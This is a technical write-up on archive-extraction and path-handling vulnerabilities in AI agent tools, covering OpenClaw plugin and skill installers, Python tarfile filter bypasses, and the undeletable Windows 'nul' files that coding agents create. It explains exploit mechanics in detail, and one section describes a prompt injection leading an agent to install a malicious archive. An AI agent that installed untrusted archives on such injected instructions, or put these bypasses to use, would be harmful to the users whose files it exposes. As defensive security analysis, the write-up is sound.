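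Packages for Node.js can have a two-part name such as `@acme/chart`, where the first part identifies the publisher. OpenClaw dropped the publisher and used the rest as the folder name, so this plugin would go into `~/.openclaw/extensions/chart`. In the example from OSV's *GHSA-qrq5-wjgg-rvqw* (2026), a plugin declares the name `@malicious/..`. Without the publisher, the name is `..`, so the installation folder becomes the parent of `extensions`. An archive entry called `notes.txt` is then written to `~/.openclaw/`, where OpenClaw keeps its state. A correct extraction loop would have accepted this entry because it was inside the destination the loop was given.

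On Windows, the installer also failed to remove backslashes from the name, so a plugin could reach folders further up the directory tree. In every case, the attack worked only if the user installed the untrusted plugin. The fix validates the plugin's identifier and then checks that the resulting folder is still inside `extensions`.

Skills had a similar weakness, judging from the tests in the February commit on archive extraction. A skill's description could specify both an archive to download and the directory in which to unpack it. If OpenClaw accepted any directory, keeping the archive's entries inside that directory gave little protection, because the skill could specify the user's home directory. By March the installer was checking that the directory was inside the skill's own tools directory.

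### A link already in the destination

The February fix checked paths as text, so it missed any symbolic links already in the destination folder. Suppose the destination is `/work/a/chart`, and it contains a link called `docs` that points to `/home/sam`. A ZIP entry named `docs/notes.txt` contains no `..` and normalises to a path inside the destination, so the extractor accepts it. When the extractor writes the file, the kernel follows the link, and the file ends up at `/home/sam/notes.txt`.

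Miggo's *GHSA-jxrq-8fm4-9p58* says this attack works only if someone unpacks an archive that the attacker controls and the link is already in the destination path. The second condition makes the attack much harder to use against strangers, because the attacker would need to know the link's name. A user might have created the link to keep a folder on another disk, or an earlier installation might have left it behind.

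The fix in version 2026.2.22 has several layers. According to OpenClaw's *fix(security): block zip symlink escape in archive extraction*, the extractor now:

- refuses to start if the destination itself is a link
- examines each component of an entry's path and refuses the entry if any of them is a link
- creates any missing folders, canonicalises the folder that will hold the file, and compares the result with the real location of the destination
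- opens the file in a mode that fails if the last component is a link, except on Windows, where the code leaves that mode out

That last protection doesn't cover the folders earlier in the path, so a race between checking the path and using it was still possible. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.3.2* describes the race, which OpenClaw fixed in version 2026.3.2.

The skill downloader also had a race condition. GitLab's *GHSA-vhwf-4x96-vqx2* (2026) explains that the downloader checked the path of the skill's tools directory as text, then used the same path again while downloading and copying the archive. A local attacker who redirected the path in between could make the downloader write elsewhere. From version 2026.3.8 onwards, the downloader canonicalises the directory immediately after the check and builds all later paths from the result. Version 2026.2.14, which fixed the handling of entry names,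 has none of these later repairs.

### Links followed while packing a skill

A program can also mishandle links when it creates an archive. OpenClaw includes a script, `package_skill.py`, that packs a skill's folder into a single `.skill` file for sharing. The script followed symbolic links and stored the contents of their targets.

An attacker could give a skill author a folder in which `example.txt` was a link to a private file. If the author packed and published the skill, the archive would contain a copy of that file. The flaw leaks data rather than writing files outside the folder, and exploiting it requires the author to run the packing script by hand on someone else's material. The fix rejects links during packing, and OpenClaw added tests for links to files and directories.

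The sources give different versions for the fix. The advisory text in GCVE's *GHSA-R6H2-5GQQ-V5V6* (2026) gives 2026.2.18 as the planned release, and NVD's *CVE-2026-27485 Detail* repeats that number. However, the advisory's machine-readable part lists 2026.2.18 as affected and 2026.2.19 as fixed. It is safer to assume the fix is in 2026.2.19, especially as both pages link to that version's release notes.

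### Versions and severity scores

| Fault | What the user had to do | Affected versions | Fixed in | Scores (CVSS 3.1 unless noted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry names, four install commands | Install an untrusted archive | 2026.1.16-2 to before 2026.2.14 | 2026.2.14 | NVD 5.5, VulnCheck 6.1 |
| Entry names, tar files | Install an untrusted plugin or hook | All before 2026.2.14 | 2026.2.14 | NVD 9.8, GitHub 8.1, VulnCheck 7.5 |
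| Folder from the plugin's name | Install an untrusted plugin | 2026.1.20 to before 2026.2.1 | 2026.2.1 | GitHub 8.1, VulnCheck 8.1, NVD 6.5 |
| Link in the destination | Unpack an untrusted ZIP where a link already exists | Up to 2026.2.21-2 | 2026.2.22 | GitLab 6.5 |
| Links followed while packing | Pack an untrusted skill folder | Up to 2026.2.17 or 2026.2.18 | 2026.2.19 | GitHub 4.6 (CVSS 4.0) |

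Severity ratings differ most for the two entry-name faults. One commit fixed both, and the advisories describe nearly the same mistake, yet the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) rated one 9.8 and the other 5.5. According to the ratings in GCVE (2026), the 9.8 is based on an attack over the network that needs no action from the user, but the advisory says the user must install the archive. VulnCheck's 7.5 is based on the same assumption. It also includes a loss of confidentiality but none of integrity, which is strange for a fault that writes files.

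GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2026-28486* (2026) shows that the score of 5.5 is based on a local attack that requires user action, and that it includes only the damage to files. That is a fair description of the write itself, but it leaves out what happens when the written file is a shell start-up script. Adding full loss of confidentiality and availability raises the score to 7.8, which is probably a better guide to the worst case for either fault.

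The NVD's score for the plugin-name fault in GCVE (2026) is lower because it doesn't include any loss of availability. Averlon's *GHSA-qrq5-wjgg-rvqw* rates the same fault critical, at 9.3, but doesn't show the ratings behind that score. The CVE record also starts the affected range at 2026.1.29-beta.1 rather than 2026.1.20, so a scanner that relied on the record could pass a version that the advisory lists as vulnerable.

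GitLab's *GHSA-jxrq-8fm4-9p58* (2026) rates the link fault medium, while Snyk's *Symlink Attack Affecting openclaw package, versions <2026.2.22* (2026) rates it high. Medium seems right because the attack depends so much on a link that is already there. OpenClaw rated the packing fault low, while GitHub's database lists it as moderate. The packing fault's score counts a small loss of integrity and no loss of confidentiality, although the fault leaks files.

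### Zed, Coder and prompts.chat

Other products had the same flaw in how they handled entry names. In the code editor Zed, an extension could download a ZIP file and have the editor unpack it. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-27800* (2026), the function `extract_zip()` did not check the entry names, so a malicious extension, once the user had installed it, could write outside the directory that Zed had assigned to it. This flaw has a CVSS 3.1 score of 7.4. Version 0.224.4 fixed it, along with a related flaw involving link entries in tar files, which has a score of 8.8 according to OSV's *CVE-2026-27976* (2026).

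Path traversal in an archive may add little to what a malicious OpenClaw plugin can already do, because the plugin runs inside the program and its own code can write to the home directory. The same applies to a malicious project that a user has trusted. Traversal matters more for skills that contain only text, and for users who unpack a plugin to read it before enabling it. It also mattered in Zed, which confines its extensions after installation, because the archive gave an extension access that Zed had meant to deny it.

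Coder's extension marketplace, a server that hosts extensions for code editors, had the fault in versions up to 2.4.1. GitLab's *Code Extension Marketplace* attributes it to the Go function `filepath.Join`, which resolves `..` but doesn't keep the result under the base directory. AGiXT's Python function `safe_join()` had the same weakness.

In prompts.chat, a site for sharing prompts and skills, the fault was in the server that supplied the archives. The server did not check the file names in skills, so an attacker could put names containing `..` into a skill's ZIP file. GCVE (2026) credits Mehmet Ince with finding the fault, CVE-2026-22661, and gives it a CVSS 3.1 score of 8.1. According to the GCVE record, an attacker could overwrite a user's shell start-up files, but only if the user's own tool unpacked the archive without checking it. NVD lists versions before 25 March 2026 as affected.

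Checking names on the server is useful because one fix protects everyone who downloads from the site, including people with faulty tools. It can't replace the check in the extractor, because the extractor also unpacks archives from other sites and from servers that an attacker controls.

### Agents that install their own skills

A developer installs editor extensions occasionally and can check who published them. An agent may look for a new skill whenever it meets an unfamiliar task, and may choose one by its description, which the skill's author wrote. If the agent has a shell, it can run the install command itself. A message containing a prompt injection could cause such an agent to install a particular archive, although OpenClaw's advisory is right that an incoming message didn't trigger the entry-name fault directly.

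Installing a skill can also involve a second archive. The tests in OpenClaw's February commit include skills whose metadata contains a web address, an archive format and an instruction to unpack the download. Someone reviewing the skill's text sees the address but not the archive's contents, and whoever controls the address can change the archive after the review.

According to the advisory on plugin names, the exposure is much lower in the many deployments where only the operator can install plugins, sometimes on a different machine from the one that runs the agent. Operators who let the agent install skills or plugins lose that protection and depend on the extractor to keep files inside the intended folder.

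An installer can make safe extraction easier by unpacking every archive into a new, empty temporary folder, where no old link can redirect a write. It can reject the archive if any entry is a link or has a name that leads outside that folder. Otherwise, it can move the files into a folder whose name it generated itself.

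## A standard extraction filter and how it was bypassed: Python's tarfile

The symbolic-link attack on OpenClaw's ZIP extractor needed a link already in the destination folder. A tar archive can supply the link itself, so extracting it can write files outside the destination folder even if that folder starts empty. Agent tools written in Python commonly use the standard library's `tarfile` module for these archives, and so does the code that models write when a user asks them to unpack something. Python's developers added filters to the module in 2023 to refuse dangerous entries, and in June 2025 they disclosed several ways to bypass them.

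### Links inside an archive

Tar, short for "tape archive", began as a format for backing up whole Unix systems, so an archive can hold symbolic links, hard links, device files and pipes as well as ordinary files and folders. Each link entry stores its name and its target in separate fields. According to Python's *tarfile* documentation, a symbolic link's target is relative to the folder that contains the link, while a hard link's target is relative to the top of the archive.

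Suppose Sam unpacks an archive with two entries into the empty folder `/work/a/chart`:

| Order | Entry name | Type | Target or contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `docs` | Symbolic link | `/home/sam` |
| 2 | `docs/notes.txt` | File | Some text |

The first entry creates a link inside the folder and writes nothing outside it. When the second entry is extracted, the kernel follows the `docs` link and writes the text to `/home/sam/notes.txt`. Without the first entry, the second would have gone into an ordinary folder called `docs`.

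A check on the names alone accepts both entries, because neither name is absolute or contains `..`. Canonicalising all the names before extraction doesn't help either, because `docs` doesn't exist yet and there is no link to follow.

Viktorin (2023), in *PEP 706*, says it is hard to work out in advance how each entry would change the disk, and that users can't be expected to do it. A program can more easily check each entry just before writing it, when the earlier entries are already on the disk. Canonicalising `docs/notes.txt` then gives `/home/sam/notes.txt`, and the program can refuse to write the file. However, refusing halfway through leaves the archive partly unpacked.

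### From a warning to a filter

The original fault needed no links. GCVE's *CVE-2007-4559* (2007) describes how an entry name containing `..` could make the functions `extract` and `extractall` overwrite arbitrary files. For more than 15 years, the main protection was a warning in the documentation never to extract untrusted archives without inspecting them first.

In 2022, researchers at the security company Trellix came across the fault and at first thought it was new. They found `tarfile` in about 588,000 repositories on GitHub, and according to TechRepublic's *350,000 open source projects at risk from Python vulnerability*, 61% of those were vulnerable.

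The `tarfile` documentation didn't explain what to inspect, a correct inspection is difficult, and a call to `extractall` looks harmless in a code review. For these reasons, in PEP 706, a formal proposal for changing Python, Viktorin dismissed some people's argument that Python was not at fault because the module behaved as documented. He also rejected an earlier idea to add a separate class called `SafeTarFile`, because no general extractor can be completely safe and because everyone who kept using the old class would still have the unsafe default. The name of AGiXT's `safe_join()` is misleading in the same way.

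PEP 706 instead added filters. A filter is a function that `tarfile` calls on each entry just before extracting it, and it can accept, alter, skip or refuse the entry. Python supplies three:

| Feature of the entry | `fully_trusted` | `tar` | `data` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name begins with a slash | Unchanged | Slash removed | Slash removed |
| Name is still absolute, such as `C:/notes.txt` on Windows | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
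| Real location is outside the destination | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Link to an absolute path or a place outside the destination | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| Device file or pipe | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| Write permission for other users | Kept | Removed | Removed |
| Recorded owner | Kept | Kept | Ignored |

With Sam's archive, the `data` filter rejects the link `docs`, while the `tar` filter creates it and rejects `docs/notes.txt`. Both filters keep the text out of Sam's home directory, but `tar` leaves the link in the workspace, where an agent's editing tool might later write through it.

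Python 3.12 added the filters but left them off by default. In 3.12 and 3.13, a call that doesn't specify a filter uses `fully_trusted` and produces a deprecation warning. Python 3.14, released in October 2025, was the first version to use `data` by default, 18 years after the original report.

Python's developers also added the filters to older versions. Viktorin's *Implement PEP 706* (2023), the April 2023 change for Python 3.11, left out the deprecation warning, so a program on that version can run without protection or warning. Vulnerability databases can make such versions look safe. INCIBE's *CVE-2007-4559* (2007) lists versions 3.7.0 up to but not including 3.8.17 as affected. Version 3.8.17 has the filters, but a plain call to `extractall` still trusts the archive completely.

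### A path too long to resolve

On 3 June 2025 Python disclosed five faults in `tarfile`. Caleb Brown, a software engineer at Google, found three of them, including the most serious, CVE-2025-4517. It let an archive write files anywhere the user could, even with the `data` filter on. OSV's *CVE-2025-4517* (2025) gives it a CVSS 3.1 score of 9.4.

In outline, the filter made this check:

```
destination = canonicalise(destination)
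target = canonicalise(destination joined to the entry's name)
if target is not inside destination, by components:
    refuse
```

This check avoids the mistakes in the earlier cases because it follows links, compares whole path components, and runs just before the write. In the conference talk *Unarchiving vulnerabilities and avoiding tarpits*, Brown describes reading the code many times and thinking it was secure, before looking at how `realpath` canonicalises paths.

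`realpath` builds the full path from left to right. At each component it calls `lstat` to check whether the component is a link, and if so it substitutes the link's target. Operating systems limit the length of a path that a program can pass in one call (4,096 bytes on Linux), but folders on disk can be nested deeply enough to have much longer paths.

When `realpath` had built a string longer than the limit, `lstat` failed with a "name too long" error. By default, `realpath` ignored the error and treated the component as if it were not a link, so any link beyond that point stayed unresolved in the result. The kernel could still follow those links, because it can start from a short name and resolve links one at a time without writing out the full path as a single string.

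A crafted archive could exploit the difference. For one of its entries, `realpath` returned a path that appeared to be inside the destination, so the filter accepted the entry. The kernel then followed the remaining links and wrote the file outside the destination.

Anthropic's Filesystem server had made a similar mistake by treating every error as a missing file. The strict setting of `realpath` raises an error when a file is missing, which doesn't suit an extractor that creates new files, so Python's developers added `ALLOW_MISSING` as part of the fix. A path that is too long now raises an error, so the filter no longer approves the entry.

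### The other four faults

Python's *Multiple CVEs (1 CRITICAL, 3 HIGH, 1 MODERATE) affecting the tarfile module* lists the remaining faults. The code changes in *Normalize link targets in tarfile, add os.path.realpath(strict='allow_missing')*, by Langa, Viktorin and colleagues, indicate what was wrong in each case.

CVE-2025-4138, rated high severity, let an archive create symbolic links that pointed outside the destination folder. A link target such as `docs/../notes.txt` leads to different places depending on whether `docs` is a folder or a link, and a later archive entry might create `docs` after the filter has checked the target. The `data` filter now normalises link targets, so this one becomes `notes.txt`. This removes the ambiguity, but it can also change where a legitimate link leads.

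CVE-2025-4330, also rated high, arose when `tarfile` couldn't create a link and extracted in its place the entry it referred to, without running the filter on that entry. CVE-2024-12718, rated moderate, arose at the end of extraction, when `tarfile` sets the dates and permissions of the folders it has made. If a later entry had replaced a folder with a link, `tarfile` could change the dates or permissions of something outside the destination. In both cases, `tarfile` now runs the filter a second time.

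CVE-2025-4435, rated high severity, was a programming mistake. Developers can set `errorlevel` to 0 so that `tarfile` skips entries the filter rejects and continues, but `tarfile` extracted those entries anyway. The code stored the filter's result in the variable that already held the original entry. When the filter rejected an entry by raising an error, the variable still held the original, which `tarfile` then extracted. The corrected code uses a separate variable that starts out empty.

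The advisory first said that only Python 3.12 and later were affected. Seth Larson, who sent it, corrected this because older versions had received the filters too. The fixes came out in 3.9.23, 3.10.18, 3.11.13, 3.12.11 and 3.13.4. The notes in the commit for 3.12 list the changes under 3.12.10, but that version came out in April 2025, before the fix.

All five faults affect programs that used an extraction filter. Programs without one fell outside the advisory only because they had no protection to bypass.

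For people who couldn't upgrade, the advisory included a few lines of code meant to reject any link whose target contained `..`. Larson replaced this code 25 minutes later. The first version had two mistakes. It used `islnk()`, which is true only for hard links, so it skipped every symbolic link. It also split the target into just two parts, the last component and everything before it, so it would have missed the `..` in `../../notes.txt`. Python's security staff made these mistakes in code written specifically for this fault, which is a strong argument against asking every developer to write their own check.

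### More bypasses in 2026

In the summer of 2026, the Python project disclosed three more ways to bypass the filters. In each case, `tarfile` used something other than what the filter had checked.

| Fault | Severity and date | What the filter checked | What `tarfile` used |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-7774 | Medium, 4 June | The link's target as stored in the archive | The normalised target |
| CVE-2026-11940 | High, 23 June | A symbolic link at its own place in the archive | The same link at a different place |
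| CVE-2026-19672 | Medium, 19 August | The file's canonical path | The unresolved name, when creating folders |

The 2025 repair appears to have caused part of the first fault. After it, the filter wrote the normalised target to the disk but still checked the original. The commit *tarfile.data_filter* makes the filter check the target it writes. The commit also corrects the handling of links whose names end in a slash, because the filter had worked out their targets from one folder too deep.

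Python's *Security-announce* (2026) attributes CVE-2026-11940 to an incomplete fix for CVE-2025-4330. When a hard link in the archive referred to a symbolic link, `tarfile` could recreate the symbolic link at the hard link's position. However, the filter checked the symbolic link at its original position, which could be deeper in the folder tree. For example, a link to `../notes.txt` stays inside the destination when it is one folder down, but leads outside when it is recreated in the top folder.

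CVE-2026-19672 was much less serious. If the destination is `/work/a/chart`, an entry named `../b/../chart/notes.txt` leaves that folder and comes back, so the filter accepted its canonical path. But `tarfile` used the original name to create the folders, including `/work/a/b`, which is outside the destination. According to *CPython* (Coopersmith, 2026), the folders outside the destination stay empty, and Windows is not affected. The attacker also has to know the destination folder's name, so unpacking into a folder with a random name prevents the attack.

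The vulnerability database Mondoo lists Python 3.10.21, 3.11.16, 3.12.14, 3.13.15, 3.14.7 and 3.15.0b4 for CVE-2026-11940, apparently as the first fixed versions. Python 3.9, whose support ended in October 2025, is not on the list. The listed versions are probably too old to include the August fix. Debian's *CVE-2026-19672* lists that fix in a patched 3.14.7 package and in the second release candidate of 3.15, while the 3.9, 3.11 and 3.13 packages are still unfixed. Debian considers the fault minor, which seems right for a fault involving empty folders.

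Python disclosed nine faults in the filters or their use in less than 15 months, including a low-severity fault in the ownership of hard-linked files. A more reliable design would use the same lookup for the check and the write, for example by opening each file from a directory handle.

### What the default protects

Even so, the filter is better than what it replaced. Before it existed, hundreds of thousands of projects each needed their own check, and most had none that worked. Python now requires packaging tools to unpack source packages with the `data` filter or equivalent checks. When someone finds a bypass, a single fix to `tarfile` covers every program that uses it. Brown argues for a central, well-tested implementation for the same reason.

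But the fix reaches them only when they upgrade. Brown said in the 2025 talk that about 42% of the clients downloading from PyPI, Python's public package index, were running vulnerable versions. Many of those clients presumably never unpack an untrusted archive, but judging by that figure, a new default takes years to reach most machines.

Code written by a model has the same problem, since it runs on whatever version of Python is installed. The documentation recommends passing `filter='data'` explicitly if the code might run on 3.13 or earlier. On a version too old to have filters, that call raises an error, which is safer than extracting without a check. A program can also set a default filter for later calls, but the default must be a function rather than the word `'data'`, because an old version would silently ignore the word and the developer would believe the filter was on.

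### What it leaves to the caller

The Python 3.14 documentation still warns against extracting untrusted archives without inspecting them first, because the `data` filter mostly controls where files go and what type they are.

The filter doesn't limit the size of extracted files. Gzip can compress repetitive data about a thousandfold, so a 10-megabyte download can fill 10 gigabytes of disk. The caller has to limit the number of files, the size of each one and the total size. An archive can also waste time without taking up much space. Python fixed CVE-2025-8194, in which a negative offset in an archive made `tarfile` loop endlessly, and disclosed another endless loop in June 2026. A service that unpacks other people's archives therefore also needs a time limit.

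The `data` filter also lets an archive overwrite existing files. If an agent unpacks an archive directly into `/work/a`, an entry named `.vscode/tasks.json` is inside the destination, so the filter accepts it and `tarfile` replaces the project's own file. The editor may then run the commands in the new file. An archive can also contain the same name twice, and the later entry then overwrites the earlier one. Tar needs this for updating backups on tape, but a reviewer who looks at only the first copy will miss the contents that end up on the disk.

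The filter only partly protects against links already in the destination folder. It follows existing symbolic links and refuses an entry that would end up outside the folder, but it can't detect an existing hard link to an outside file. It also doesn't protect against another process that changes the folder during extraction. The documentation recommends extracting into a new temporary folder, which also prevents accidental overwriting and makes it easy to delete what a failed extraction leaves behind.

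It also recommends refusing symbolic links if the program doesn't need them. A custom filter can refuse both kinds of link and leave everything else to `data`:

```
def no_links(member, path):
    if member.issym() or member.islnk():
        raise tarfile.FilterError("links are not allowed")
    return tarfile.data_filter(member, path)
```

Rejecting archives that contain links would have been a good precaution, because every fault that let an archive write a file outside the destination depended on a link, except the one with `errorlevel`. It also stops some legitimate archives from unpacking, but a skill or a set of data files rarely needs links.

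Python fixed a low-severity fault, CVE-2025-13462, in which `tarfile` could interpret a crafted archive differently from other tar software. Inspecting an archive with a different program is therefore not fully reliable, because the scanner might approve one set of files while `tarfile` extracts another.

The filter does not check names that a program reads from the unpacked files. In June 2026 Python disclosed that pip, its package installer, had treated the names of a package's start-up scripts as paths, so a package could install a script outside the intended directory. OpenClaw's plugin installer had a similar weakness because it took a folder name from the plugin's description.

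A file name that stays inside the destination can still cause trouble on some systems. Python's documentation suggests checking for control characters, names that differ only in capitalization, and Windows special device names.

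## Reserved device names: the nul files that coding agents leave on Windows

Windows reserves a few file names for devices, including `NUL`, the null device, which discards whatever a program writes to it. Since 2025, people who use coding agents on Windows have found files called `nul` in their projects that File Explorer and the `del` command can't remove. The files appear when a command meant to discard output runs in a shell that treats `nul` as an ordinary file name. No attacker is involved, and the files stay inside the workspace.

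### From a redirection to a file

A command-line program has separate output streams for its results and its error messages, and a shell can redirect each to a file. The operator `>` redirects the results, `2>` redirects the errors, and `2>&1` sends the errors wherever the results are going. To discard output, a user redirects it to the null device, which is called `nul` in cmd, the traditional Windows command prompt, and `/dev/null` in a Unix shell.

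Claude Code ran its commands on Windows in Git Bash, a Unix-style shell that comes with Git for Windows. Michael Christiansen explained the problem in a comment on a December 2025 blog post by the software developer Rick Strahl. The model has the information that it is on Windows, so it writes something like `command > nul 2>&1`, which would be correct in cmd. Bash treats `nul` as a file in the working directory and creates it before starting the command. The output goes into that file, which stays empty if the command prints nothing.

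In Claude Code's changelog, Anthropic describes the fault as "CMD-style `2>nul` redirection in Git Bash". Another reader of the same post had this backwards and blamed Unix-style redirection on Windows.

### The reserved names and their origin

Microsoft's *Naming Files, Paths, and Namespaces* lists 30 reserved names:

- `CON` (the console), `PRN` (the printer), `AUX` (an auxiliary device) and `NUL`
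- `COM0` to `COM9`, for serial ports
- `LPT0` to `LPT9`, for parallel printer ports
- `COM` and `LPT` followed by a superscript 1, 2 or 3, which Windows also accepts as digits

The names are reserved in any capitalization, for folders as well as files. Under the traditional rule, adding an extension doesn't change this, so `NUL.txt` and `NUL.tar.gz` both refer to the null device.

These rules come from DOS 1.0, the 1981 operating system for the IBM PC. Microsoft's *What's the deal with those reserved filenames like NUL and CON?* explains them with the example of an assembler, a program that turns low-level code into machine code. The assembler always wrote a listing file and added `.LST` to the name the user typed. A user who wanted the listing on paper typed `PRN`, and the assembler opened `PRN.LST`. This worked without any special code for printers because DOS treated `PRN` as the printer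 even when it had an extension.

DOS 1.0 had no subdirectories. When DOS 2.0 added them, older programs still looked for the devices in the same directory as their files, so the names had to work in every directory, whereas Unix normally keeps its devices in one, `/dev`. According to OS/2 Museum, a site on the history of PC operating systems, Windows NT, the basis of today's Windows, had to support the names too because so much software already used them when Microsoft designed it. Batch files, for instance, tested whether a directory existed by looking for `nul` inside it.

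OS/2 Museum's article, written about 30 years after the DOS 2.0 decision, predicts that if Microsoft dropped the reserved-name rule, batch files that redirect output to `NUL` would start creating files of that name "all over the place". Coding agents have already created such files by redirecting output to `NUL` in a shell that doesn't apply the rule.

### What changed in Windows 11

Windows 11 dropped part of the rule. According to Microsoft's *File path formats on Windows systems*, earlier versions treated even `CON.TXT` and `COM1.TXT\file1.txt` as devices, but Windows 11 does not. On Python's bug tracker, eryksun (2021) reported that device names with an extension had become ordinary names, and that most device names now worked only without a directory in front. The exception was `nul`, which Windows 11 still reserved in every directory.

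| Path a Windows program opens | Windows 10 | Windows 11 |
|---|---|---|
| `CON` | Console | Console |
| `C:\work\a\CON` | Console | Ordinary file |
| `C:\work\a\NUL` | Null device | Null device |
| `C:\work\a\NUL.txt` | Null device | Ordinary file |

Agents keep leaving behind files named `nul`, the only name that Windows 11 still reserves everywhere. Users have reported undeletable `nul` files on both versions of Windows.

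The change also broke programs that relied on the old rule. *Windows 11 and NUL* describes an application that discarded a compiler's output by naming the output file `NUL.o`. A user on Windows 11 complained that these files were piling up. A short test script in *Windows 11 and NUL* left no files on Windows 10 but left a 12-byte `NUL.o` on Windows 11.

The script also left an empty file called `NUL` on Windows 11 after writing text to the name `NUL:.o`. The text probably went into an alternate data stream, which is extra data that NTFS, the usual Windows file system, can attach to a file under a name that follows a colon. If so, an ordinary Windows program can create a `NUL` file by accident, without a Unix-style shell.

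A 2024 copy of Microsoft's page on naming files still described `NUL.txt` as equivalent to `NUL`. Treating them as equivalent is safer when choosing a file name, because the file may end up on a Windows 10 machine.

### The Win32 layer and the `\\?\` prefix

Most Windows programs open files through Win32, a set of functions built on the NT layer, the core of the operating system. Win32 reserves the device names. When a program requests `C:\work\a\nul`, Win32 recognises the device name and replaces the whole path with `\\.\nul`. The NT layer then looks up `nul` in its table of devices, so the request never reaches the file system, even though NTFS itself allows a file called `nul`.

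Programs that don't go through Win32, such as Git Bash and WSL (the Windows Subsystem for Linux, which runs Linux programs on Windows), can therefore create such files and use them normally. Git Bash gets this ability from Cygwin, the older Unix-like environment it is based on, but Cygwin didn't always have it. Levedahl (2008), in *Commit cce8d6fdb introduces file t/t5100/nul, git tree is now incompatible with Cygwin*, reported that Git's own source code could no longer be checked out on Cygwin because somebody had added a test file called `nul`, which Cygwin failed to create, giving the error "File exists". Later versions of Cygwin open files through the NT layer, which avoids that error but makes stray `nul` files possible.

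A Win32 program can bypass the reserved-name rule by putting `\\?\` in front of a full path. Win32 then passes the rest of the path to the file system without interpreting it. Barré gives two .NET examples in *Reserved filenames on Windows (CON, PRN, AUX, NUL...)*. Writing to `NUL` creates no file, but writing to `\\?\c:\sample\NUL` does.

The prefix also turns off the rest of Win32's normalisation, though permissions still apply. Win32 no longer converts forward slashes to backslashes, resolves `..`, or removes dots and spaces from the end of a name, so the path has to be complete and exact.

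The similar prefix `\\.\` is for devices. `\\.\NUL` always means the null device, whatever the working directory. A program needs this form to open a serial port numbered above 9, such as `\\.\COM56`, because Windows has no reserved name for it. (Device names can also carry a path past a containment check, as happened in Node.js.)

### Deleting a nul file

On Windows 11, according to *How to Delete the Un-deletable "nul" File Created by Claude Console*, deleting the file in the graphical interface does nothing and `del nul` gives an error. Both go through Win32, which looks for the device instead of the file. With the prefix, the command works:

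`del "\\?\C:\work\a\nul"`

*File Operations*, a set of notes, gives the same kind of command for files left by Claude Code and warns that the command must be run in cmd, not in PowerShell, the newer Windows shell. In PowerShell, `del` is an alias for another command that handles paths differently.

The file is usually easier to delete with the kind of program that made it. In Git Bash, `rm nul` removes it because `rm` looks up the name the same way the redirection did. OS/2 Museum notes that Microsoft recommended a Unix-style `rm` for deleting files with reserved names.

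A developer at the monitoring company Datadog removed `nul` by running `git clean -fd` in WSL. This command also deletes every other untracked file and folder, except those Git is set to ignore, so it may delete new source files that an agent has written and nobody has committed. Running `git clean -nd` first lists what would be deleted.

### What the file breaks

Strahl ran into the problem as the developer of Markdown Monster, a Windows text editor with a panel that lists the files in a folder. Its error logs began to fill with failures for a path called `\\.\nul`, which nobody had typed. The panel read the file names, including `nul`, from the file system and then checked whether each file was hidden. For `nul`, Win32 looked up the attributes of the device instead of the file. The device has no such attributes, so the program raised an error.

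Any program that lists a folder and then looks up each name can fail in this way, because the listing and the lookup lead to different objects. Strahl tried two repairs. The first catches the error and treats the file as hidden. The second tells .NET to leave devices out of the listing, after which the errors stopped appearing in the logs. The first still looks more dependable, because the `nul` on the disk is an ordinary file and a filter for devices probably wouldn't recognise it. Strahl never managed to reproduce the fault, so could not test either repair against it.

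Git can also fail on these names. *Windows reserved device names* describes a project with 495 images in a folder called `public/aux`. `git add` reported that the first image didn't exist and stopped with "adding files failed". A stray `nul` should also stop `git add .`, which tries to add everything in the project. This happens even inside Git Bash, because `git` there is an ordinary Win32 program, unlike the shell that starts it.

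Under WSL, however, `git add .` would accept the file, and a developer who didn't notice could commit it. The problem then spreads to colleagues on Windows. Atlassian's *"error: invalid path" during git clone to Windows client* describes a project that contained a file called `con.h`. Git downloaded all 13.91 GiB of the project and then failed to create the working files.

### Responses from Datadog, Cursor and Anthropic

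Some projects began by giving the agents instructions. In *Add Windows Command Line Best Practices to AGENTS.md*, NachoEchevarria (2025) added a section to the file that agents read when they work on Datadog's .NET tracer, a tool for monitoring .NET programs. The project merged the change on 23 December. The new section warns against `>nul` and `2>nul`, refers to issue 4928 in Claude Code's public tracker, and offers three alternatives: letting the error messages appear, writing the full device path `\\.\NUL`, or using PowerShell or a dedicated tool.

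The first is the most reliable, since a few extra lines of error output do no harm. The device path works in cmd, but Bash treats an unquoted backslash as an escape character and would turn `\\.\NUL` into `\.NUL`. The right name in Git Bash is `/dev/null`, which the summary of the change leaves out. Such an instruction also works only in one project, and only when the model follows it.

In *LLM Generates Undeletable NUL Files in Workspace*, a forum thread about a December 2025 version of Cursor, a user proposed that the editor block or rename files with reserved names. A staff member promised a ticket for checking file names on Windows. The user, who was running a Claude model, had seen the same files with Cline, another coding agent, and later saw two more `nul` files appear during long responses. The thread closed automatically 22 days after the last reply, and nobody had posted a cause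 or fix.

The cause was probably the same redirection, since the files appeared in several products that all used a Claude model. If so, the proposed check wouldn't have been enough, because it would examine the names that the model gives to the file-writing tool. In a redirection, the name is part of a shell command, and the shell creates the file.

Anthropic fixed the fault in Claude Code 2.1.69, released on 5 March 2026, about ten weeks after Datadog added its rule. The changelog entry describes the same problem as issue 4928 but doesn't cite the issue or explain how the fix works. One way to fix it is to replace `nul` with `/dev/null` in the command before Bash runs it. This requires parsing the command properly, because a simple search for `> nul` would also change a command that writes to `nul.txt`.

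Later releases depended less on Git Bash. Version 2.1.84, released on 26 March, added an optional PowerShell tool, and at the end of April Anthropic announced that Claude Code could run on Windows without Git Bash. PowerShell opens files through Win32, so redirecting output to `nul` in PowerShell can't leave a file behind.

An agent's file-writing tool still needs its own check, since a model may choose a name like `aux.txt` or `con.h` for a good reason. Barré points out that .NET's list of invalid characters doesn't cover reserved names, so a program that relies on it will accept them. The check has to look at every component of the path, ignore capitalization, and compare only the part before the first dot. It is also worth running on Linux and macOS, where a file with a reserved name causes no trouble until somebody clones the project on Windows.

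## Drive letters and equivalent spellings: Windows paths in Node.js

A program written with Unix in mind can mishandle other Windows path rules besides device names like `NUL`. A Windows path can begin with a drive letter or the name of another machine, and several different strings can lead to the same file. OpenClaw, LibreChat and the MCP Filesystem server all run on Node.js, whose `path` module joins and normalises file names, so a mistake in that module can affect tools that share no other code. In January 2025 the Node.js project fixed a mistake in how the module handled drive names. In July it fixed a similar mistake with device names that the January fix had missed.

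### How a Windows path can begin

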